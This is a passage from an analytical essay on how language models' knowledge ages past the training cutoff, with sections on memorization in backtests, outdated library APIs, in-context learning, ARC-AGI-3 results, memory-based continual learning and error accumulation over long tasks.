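| Wikipedia pages | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| NumPy documentation | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Answers about mathematics | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The right-hand column averages over gaps that range from a month to many years, so its figures are not yearly rates and are more useful for comparing rows. Mathematics and NumPy, a numerical computing library that dates from 1995, didn't age at all by this measure. PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016 that still changes quickly, aged the most. A team that uses a model mainly for mathematics or for code in a settled library would therefore have little reason to worry about the model's knowledge cutoff.

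Perplexity is an indirect measure, though. It rises when the formatting of web pages changes, which matters little to people asking questions. Li and colleagues looked for tests that score answers as right or wrong, but at this scale the results were too noisy to use.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. To find it, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave a model the lowest perplexity.

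The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. These older versions got in because new snapshots of the web contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ in small ways, such as spacing.

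Models trained on another collection, the Pile, had effective cutoffs that almost exactly matched the stated date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, because the Pile's makers deliberately included that copy three times. When the developers of one such model removed the duplicates, its effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer can therefore influence the effective cutoff by choosing how often to repeat recent material.

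Having little training text about recent events has a similar effect, even without old copies. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5 and smaller models on medical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy fell roughly linearly from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The paper suggests that training data contain more text about older guidelines because doctors and researchers have had more time to cite them.

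Some models' knowledge does stop abruptly. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, all with answers that would have been hard to guess in advance. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates when a model's average score dropped suddenly. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, which is consistent with its declared cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff.

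Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training may have ended in early 2023, with only selective additions later. But at the first drop, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If a refusal scores zero, the average for the questions it did answer was about 1.75 both before and after, so the increase in refusals accounts for almost all of the first drop. The model may have had less knowledge of the later events and detected this, or Anthropic may have trained it to be more cautious about them. In contrast, the answers that GPT-OSS-120B did give got much worse.

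A later training cutoff doesn't guarantee usable knowledge either. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models check academic references, where a typical mistake is to reject a real recent paper as fabricated. Qwen3-235B, whose training data run to June 2025, was still among the worst on papers from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 59.5% of those papers. *HALLMARK* also found that rewording the prompt changed false rejection rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

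Users can't reliably determine a model's cutoff by asking it. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from text about older chatbots or generated by them.

### News forecasts and memorized answers

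Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested eight models on questions about news from January 2020 to December 2024. Language models wrote the 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from each day's news and worded them as forecasts, such as whether a committee would approve a bill by a certain month. Over the five years, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions (a relative decline of 21.6%) and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions (11.3%).

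Part of this decline comes from refusals, which counted as wrong. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, scored 36% on true-or-false questions from 2024, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The knowledge cutoff had no consistent effect on the rate of decline. After GPT-4's cutoff, the drop in its accuracy sped up from 4.2% to 18.5% per year on multiple-choice questions but slowed from 5.8% to 2.0% per year on true-or-false questions.

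A drop in accuracy at the training cutoff is hard to interpret because the task changes there. Questions about earlier events test memory, even if they are worded as predictions, while questions about later events require forecasting. Let m be the share of older questions whose answers the model has memorized, and let s be its success rate on the rest. Its score is m + (1 − m)s before the cutoff and s afterward, which is a drop of m(1 − s). If the model has memorized 40% of the answers and gets half of the others right, its score falls from 70% to 50% even though its forecasting has not gotten worse.

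In this simple model, the score drops once and then stays level, so a decline that continues for months after the cutoff must have another cause. Dai and colleagues did find further decline in several models, though they had few months of data after the latest cutoffs. Some of this decline would occur with any forecaster, since a person who stopped reading the news in April would also predict May's events better than December's. A gentle slope before the cutoff doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because memorized answers become rarer as coverage gets thinner.

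This confusion can cost the most money in trading. Developers usually backtest trading agents, which means testing them on past markets. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded the stocks of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large US companies, in two six-month periods, one in the middle of 2021, before the cutoff, and one in the second half of 2024. The researchers chose periods with similar market returns, 13.8% and 13.4%. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

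Two further tests point to memory as the cause. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 answered 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023. Their average accuracy was 85% on the prices of particular stocks on particular days and 93% on how stocks had reacted to events. A model that can recall these facts can do well in a backtest with little analysis of the news. In the second test, the researchers altered the prices, news and indicators that the agents received, but 69% to 82% of their predictions stayed the same.

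These results are not conclusive. They cover only one period on each side of the cutoff, and matching the two periods by index return does not make individual stocks equally easy to pick in both. A sensible trader might also have ignored some of the altered inputs. Still, the recall scores are high enough that nobody should take a backtest from before the cutoff at face value.

If memory is the explanation, the backtest overstated the agents' skill from the start, and that skill didn't decay after October 2023. Newer parameters would then improve results in a backtest on 2024 without improving next year's trading. Li, Zeng and colleagues found something like this when they trained two small models on stock data from 2020 to 2022. One model's accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72%, while its accuracy on unseen data fell by 22% of its original value.

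Asking a model which outcomes it already knows is not a reliable way to decide what to leave out of a backtest. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared what GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other models could answer about 2,226 facts with what they claimed to know, and found the claims unreliable. The study also included models such as DatedGPT, whose developers trained them only on text from before a fixed date. A backtest that starts after that date can't benefit from memorized outcomes, though these models may be weaker in other ways.

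### Outdated code

Code is easier to study than news, because a researcher can install a particular version of a library and see whether the program runs. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names the version to use, and hidden tests run the model's code. The best models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about half.

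That result is weak evidence about how a model's knowledge ages after the cutoff. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, and Misra and colleagues chose them to fall within most models' training data. The models had probably seen the right interface, as well as several wrong ones from other versions. Training on newer data would add more versions for them to mix up.

A success rate of 50% also doesn't show how many of the failures come from changing interfaces, since some of the problems may just be hard. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing functions that had changed with functions that had stayed the same, across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Models had to fill in missing calls in real programs, name a function from its description and recall a function's exact arguments.

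Scores were almost level across versions for functions that had not changed, but fell in newer versions for functions that had. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test, scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changed functions. Among three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, the larger ones did better overall, but their scores fell at about the same rate as the smallest model's.

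Cipollone and colleagues found that the time between a version's release and a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. A more likely reason is that programmers adopt new versions slowly, so little code for a recent version exists when a model is trained. If so, even a newly trained model would be weak on recent versions. Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference, so they were failing to use information in their context.

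The models in this test had no tools and could not reason before answering, which makes them look worse than a coding agent would in practice. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes hundreds of calls in one pass and checks the documentation only when something prompts it to. An outdated call often still runs, so no error appears. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) gives some idea of how common this is. In a test where each problem had both a current function and an outdated one that still worked, the best of its specially adapted models used the current function correctly in 26.8% of cases. Accepting the outdated function as well added only 4.9 points, so most of the failures had other causes.

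### What current documents restore

When Dai and colleagues gave models the article behind each question, accuracy was close to 90%. In most models it still declined for later articles, and they attribute this decline to outdated representations of language inside the models. That may be right, but the later questions may also have been harder. They had no control model trained on text through 2024, and they changed the question-writing models that autumn.

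Ordinary search helped less. Dai and colleagues gave the models the five best-matching articles published before the event. Recent articles improved accuracy, but the downward trend remained. Articles older than the model's own knowledge sometimes made Llama 3 8B do worse than it did with no articles, so a search system with an outdated index can make a model less accurate.

In *GitChameleon 2.0*, giving the models retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so these figures understate how much the right documentation could help. Showing the model the error from a failed sample test and letting it try again helped more, bringing GPT-4.1 to 63.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9%. Using error messages also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which function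 has changed.

Cipollone and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 20 points from documentation. In their test, the documentation was a description of the missing function with the function's name removed. Part of the gain must come from the description telling the model what the programmer wanted, which would help even if the function had never changed.

A model can also receive the right document and not follow it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes that maintainers had made to software libraries after December 2023, giving the models a short description of each change. Only 74.6% of the resulting programs used the new interface, and 42.6% of those ran. When the models also had the full documentation, 66.4% ran. Asking the models to reason about the task and check their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points.

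Old knowledge sometimes overrode new instructions, but this accounted for a minority of the failures in this study. Among programs that didn't take up the change, 42.1% left out the required function, and 16.4% used the old interface. Programs that did take it up but failed to run often passed wrong arguments. Of the 270 changes, 97 were new functions, so the models had no old version to fall back on. Ashik and colleagues tested older or smaller models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and did not measure how often these models write working code for unchanged functions.

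Retrieval helps only if the software searches. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed medical attention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds without expressing doubt, although the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. The question didn't mention a date or ask for the latest rules, so there was no obvious reason for the user or the software to search.

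Models sometimes get the current date wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a case involving Nano Banana, a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025. When someone asked it for the main events of December 2024, it replied that the date was in the future, although its stored knowledge should have covered that month. This may be because most training text dates from well before the cutoff, so the model learns a "present" that is some way in the past. The harness can put today's date in the context, but the model may not use it, just as a model in the coding tests could be given the right version and still answer for another one.

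## How a model with fixed parameters adapts through its context

A correct date or version number in the context helps only if the model uses it. Models can also pick up a rule or notation they have never seen before from the context and apply it a few lines later. This is in-context learning, a change in behavior that comes from information in the context, with no change in parameters. The truth of premise 3, that a model with fixed parameters can't adapt enough, depends mostly on how much models can learn this way.

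As with the program that reads the clock, only the input changes. We can write the model's output as f(x, c), where x is the current question and c is the rest of the context. The answer to x can change with c while f stays the same.

### Learning a rule from two examples

Suppose a user makes up an operation called "glim", writes that glim 3 is 7 and glim 5 is 11, and then asks for glim 10. The operation is new, so the model can't have memorized the answer. An idealized learner would give each of several candidate rules an initial probability and revise the probabilities after each example. Say it considers three rules and allows for mistakes by assuming that an example agrees with the true rule 90% of the time and that any particular wrong number has a 1% chance of appearing.

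| Candidate rule | Initial probability | glim 3 | glim 5 | Probability after both examples | glim 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 60% | 7 | 9 | 2% | 14 |
| Double and add 1 | 30% | 7 | 11 | 97% | 21 |
| Triple and subtract 2 | 10% | 7 | 13 | under 1% | 28 |

The first example fits all three rules, so it changes nothing, and the learner's best guess for glim 10 is still 14. The second example fits only "double and add 1", which multiplies that rule's odds against each of the others by 90. The best guess becomes 21. In symbols, with r standing for a rule,

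p(y | x, c) = Σ_r p(y | x, r) p(r | c)

The examples in c change only the last factor, the probability of each rule. If the user deletes the examples, these probabilities return to their original values.

This calculation only illustrates what a language model's output can look like, and the model doesn't keep a list of rules like this. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each token draws on information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The parameters determine how the network calculates the share that each earlier token contributes, but the shares depend on the context, so a network with the same parameters can perform a different computation after two lines of examples.

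A rule that starts out a million times less likely than the favorite overtakes it after four examples that fit only the unlikely rule, because each example multiplies the rule's odds against the favorite by 90, and 90⁴ is about 66 million. But a rule with an initial probability of zero never overtakes the favorite, however many examples the user supplies.

### Where the ability comes from

According to one common account, in-context learning is a learning procedure that the model acquires during training. Training text is full of passages that follow a pattern set earlier in the same document, such as glossaries, tables, worked exercises, and programs that define a function and then call it. The model often can't predict these passages from memory alone, because the pattern is particular to the document. Inferring the pattern improves its predictions, so training adjusts the parameters to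 make the model better at doing this. The trained model can then learn from its context faster than it learned during training, and without changing its parameters.

If this is right, the initial probabilities come from training too, and models should adapt most easily to problems that resemble what they trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, makes a similar argument in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on what is correct, whereas people's ability to reason isn't tied to their knowledge of a domain in this way.

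Its most concrete evidence comes from the foundation's older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colors, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained on enough similar puzzles to cover much of what the private test puzzles required. This is clearer evidence that the model was familiar with the test than that its ability to adapt is limited, since a model that has learned the code can still have to work out each new rule.

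### ARC-AGI-3, a test with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a severe test of premise 3. Each environment is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid whose cells can take 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, work out the game's mechanics, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

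The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, and the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed on first sight. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, in two sets of 55. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately made their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. The leaderboard scores for frontier models come from the semi-private set, which is one of the two sets of 55.

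Scores depend on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

The baseline is the action count of a middling player among those who finished the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The foundation stops the run at five times the baseline. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

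With this formula, an agent can make some progress and still score below 1%. One that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score 0.7%. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. The best scores were very different eight months later.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
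|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the other models' scores there match their adapter scores.

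### The same model with a better memory of the game

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a shorter version. With the same parameters and the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

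OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, described in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. These scores are from the easier public games, which is why the first is higher than the 7.8% in the table. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific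 settings to keep comparisons fair. That rule is reasonable for ranking models, but it meant the official score understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could learn with its parameters fixed.

Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, does even more. It has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol it reached 95.35% on the public games. Some of the credit belongs to the harness's designers. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a harness can contain strategies that work only on games its designers know. One such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the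 better result for each.

GPT-6 Astra needed less help of this kind. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact sets of logical rules and tracking the state of play in its own shorthand. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but said the key question was how robust the ability is outside such tests.

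### What the new training contributed

OpenAI's score on the standard harness rose from 0.2% in March to 70.3% in November. New training probably accounts for most of that rise, since each of its models has different parameters. Context alone did very little for GPT-5.4, which is a fair point in favor of continual learning. But developers finish training a model before they release it, and GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the private games without any parameter updates during play. The foundation acknowledges a small risk that semi-private games leak to developers through their testing interfaces.

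Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new training improved the models' general reasoning or gave them practice on large numbers of similar games, which *ARC-AGI-3* counts as a form of overfitting. ARC Prize credited better general reasoning for Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, and The Decoder reported that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and solved five environments that no model had solved before.

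In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on the puzzles, 83.9%, but 72.44% on the games. Differences in harness may explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that inferring a rule from given examples and finding one by experiment are different abilities, and that a model can acquire the first without much of the second.

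On the older puzzles, the strongest entries in the foundation's 2024 and 2025 competitions used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while it works on the test. They reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 has since scored 98.5% and 95.8% with its parameters fixed, so updating them during the test wasn't necessary. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, though, because the 2025 winner had only 4 billion parameters.

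A smaller model can also do well on the games without such updates. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed version of an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Each agent tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system was not trained on the test games.

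So premise 3 is false for these games, given a capable model and a harness that preserves its reasoning. But the games suit this kind of learning in some ways. Each one waits while the agent thinks, shows the result of every action immediately, and is short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes. Thinking also costs money, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game.

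### Stored lessons in a simulated bank

A model loses what it learns about a game when its context ends, unless the harness saves those lessons. *CLIN* (2023) had already described an agent that improved over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks by updating a written memory. When the agent moved to a new environment, the memory raised its initial performance by 4 points, and further updates there added another 17 points.

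*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank. A language model played a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent had to search about 700 policy documents to learn the bank's rules and which tools it could use. A task succeeded if the database ended in the right state. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, in a new conversation each time, and completed all the first attempts before starting any second attempt.

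The researchers compared three versions of an agent that ran on Mistral Large, an open-weight model. The baseline could search the policies but remembered nothing between conversations. The "experience" version found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The "instruction" version also received the correct sequence of actions when it failed. Both of these versions then wrote a short rule to memory in the form "when this situation arises, do that". After a failure without a correction, the agent could record only what to avoid. In later conversations, the agent had to search the memory itself, though the harness reminded it to do so.

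| Version | Average success rate | Gain over baseline (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.064 | | 13 of 97 |
| Experience | 0.103 | 0.039 (0.008 to 0.072) | 16 of 97 |
| Instruction | 0.170 | 0.106 (0.057 to 0.157) | 32 of 97 |

These averages include the first attempts, when the memory held little useful information. With instruction, the agent solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, 18 on the second, 16 on the third and 23 on the fourth. With experience alone, the number rose from 5 to 14. Of the 84 tasks the baseline never solved, the instructed agent solved 22 at least once, and the agent with experience alone solved 5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, gained even more from instruction. Its success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397, and it solved 48 tasks on the fourth attempt.

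The agents didn't always keep what they had learned. After solving a task, the instructed Mistral agent solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent with experience alone and 83% for Sonnet 5 with instruction. Every version of the Mistral agent solved 3.1% of tasks on all four attempts, but this measure can't show learning because it excludes tasks that an agent fails at first and then learns to solve.

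Tablan and colleagues argue that the instructed agent did more than store answers. It had received the verified solution to each failed task before meeting the same task again, but the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent still had to recognize when a rule applied. They also gave each model the memory that the other had built. Mistral Large's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Sonnet 5's memory, well above what it achieved with its own, and Sonnet 5's rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's. The rules were therefore probably not usable only by the model that wrote them. This gives memory a practical advantage over learning in the parameters, because a company can keep the memory when its provider retires the model.

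But the lessons didn't carry over from one task to another. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, its memory held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet its success rate on first attempts was no better than the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to handle recurring situations, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of situation. The feedback was also always correct, the researchers ran each version only once, and their own company makes the memory system.

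Jaglan and Barnes (2025), in *Continual Learning, Not Training*, offer better evidence of carry-over. In their system, GPT-5 watched the smaller GPT-5-mini investigate a simulated cyberattack and wrote guidance for later questions about it. GPT-5-mini's success rate was 54.1% with this system and 33.7% alone. The same guidance, with nothing added, also raised its success rate on a different attack from 28% to 41%. On the first attack, though, its success rate stayed at roughly 52% to 57% from the early questions to the late ones, while the number of tokens per question fell by a third. The growing guidance therefore reduced token use but hardly improved accuracy, and some of the overall gain must have come from a stronger model's advice.

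### Tests of learning from one task to the next

If tasks have nothing in common, even a perfect memory of earlier ones won't help an agent with the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. It compares these with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee any overlap, and finds that the ordinary ones distinguish poorly between good and bad memory designs. An agent that doesn't improve over a series of unrelated tasks hasn't necessarily failed to learn.

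*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also uses tasks with a common structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a product database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so what it learns from early questions should help it with later ones. The other tasks cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

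A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers run each system with and without its earlier experience. They measure the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that averages 0.5 out of 1 without experience and 0.6 with it has a gain of 20%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

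| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
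| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it when both used the same model. The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned quickly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software and the disease studies.

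These results support premise 3, but they are dated. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successors are far better at learning within a game. The test also didn't include any system that updates its parameters, so we can't tell from it whether such a system would have done better. *ContinualSkillBench*, which gives agents 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, similarly finds that working through them in order usually helps, but the benefit varies a lot between models and domains.

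*Harness Continual Learning*, whose method tests each new version of the harness before adopting it, reports larger improvements on household tasks in a text-based simulator. A small open model averaged 47.1% with an unchanging harness. With an updated harness, it reached 61.7% when the method rejected any version that broke something the agent could do before, and 63.0% without that check. But performance on earlier types of task fell from its peak by an average of 10.9% without the check and 2.6% with it. So rewriting an agent's instructions can make it lose an old skill even though its parameters haven't changed. The method's advantage over other ways of updating a harness is less certain. MemRL, an existing memory method, averaged 60.7%, and a handful of the 134 test episodes could account for the difference.

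### Where learning through text runs into trouble

A context has a maximum length, so during a long run some of its contents eventually have to be dropped or shortened. Compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter summary, avoids the abrupt loss that hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also loses information. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which compaction destroyed 60% of the stored facts and silently removed some of the limits on the agent's behavior. Saving material in files avoids the length limit, but the agent then has to find it again. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. According to Faisal, their work took first place in the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition.

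With a full record, an agent also doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter. When it takes notes on its third database question, for example, it doesn't yet know what information it will need for the thirtieth. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both gained less when they relied on their own notes than when they kept the full history, and GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much.

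Sometimes the stored lesson is wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents held on to mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were incorrect. In the disease studies, agents appeared to learn from coincidental correlations. A wrong rule in memory can do more damage than a single wrong answer, since the agent may apply it to every similar case and other agents may read it too. For this reason, the banking agent couldn't save anything mid-conversation, and it could record only warnings when it had failed and didn't know the right answer. Both precautions depend on a reliable verdict at the end about whether the agent succeeded, which many real tasks don't provide.

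Some skills are also hard to put into words. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how they know. Examples can convey some of this, just as two examples conveyed the rule for glim without anyone stating it, but they take up space in the context, and the model must already have a procedure that generalizes from them correctly. None of these experiments tests such skills. The ARC-AGI-3 games are even turn-based so that they depend on reasoning and not on reflexes. A model that could update its parameters would probably gain the most on skills like the mechanic's, which people acquire through long practice.

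## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Premise 4, that errors accumulate over many steps, concerns much longer work than the ARC-AGI-3 games. The usual argument for it is arithmetic. Suppose a coding agent has to make 100 changes to a program, gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and fails the task if any change is wrong. It then succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 37% if p is 99% and 90% if p is 99.9%.

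| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

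The agent can get the same benefit by catching and repairing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it errs on 1% of changes but repairs nine in ten of those errors, one error remains per 1,000 changes, and its chance of completing all 100 changes correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Running the program's tests after each change might be enough to achieve this.

Uncaught errors limit an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its changes, and a fifth of those errors come from misunderstanding the request, tests that it writes with the same misunderstanding will pass. Even if it caught every other error, 0.2% of its changes would still be wrong, and it would have an 82% chance of making 100 changes without an uncaught error. Updating the agent's parameters would help only if it made the agent make fewer errors or catch more of them.

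### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In the arithmetic above, an error at one step has no effect on the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how badly a learner that copies an expert can perform when its errors do affect later steps. One example is a driving program trained on recordings of a good human driver. The recordings mostly show the car in the middle of its lane. If the program drifts toward the edge, it receives camera images that its training hardly covered, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again and drift further. The program's own actions cause this covariate shift.

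Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps, the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where ε is the program's average error rate in the situations that the expert reaches, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 errors. Over the whole run, the chance of making any error in the expert's situations is at most Tε, or 10%. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first step and the program never recovers, so it has a 10% chance of getting all 100 steps wrong, an average of 10 errors per run. If the risk is instead the same at every step, the average is about 5, because the first error typically comes about halfway through.

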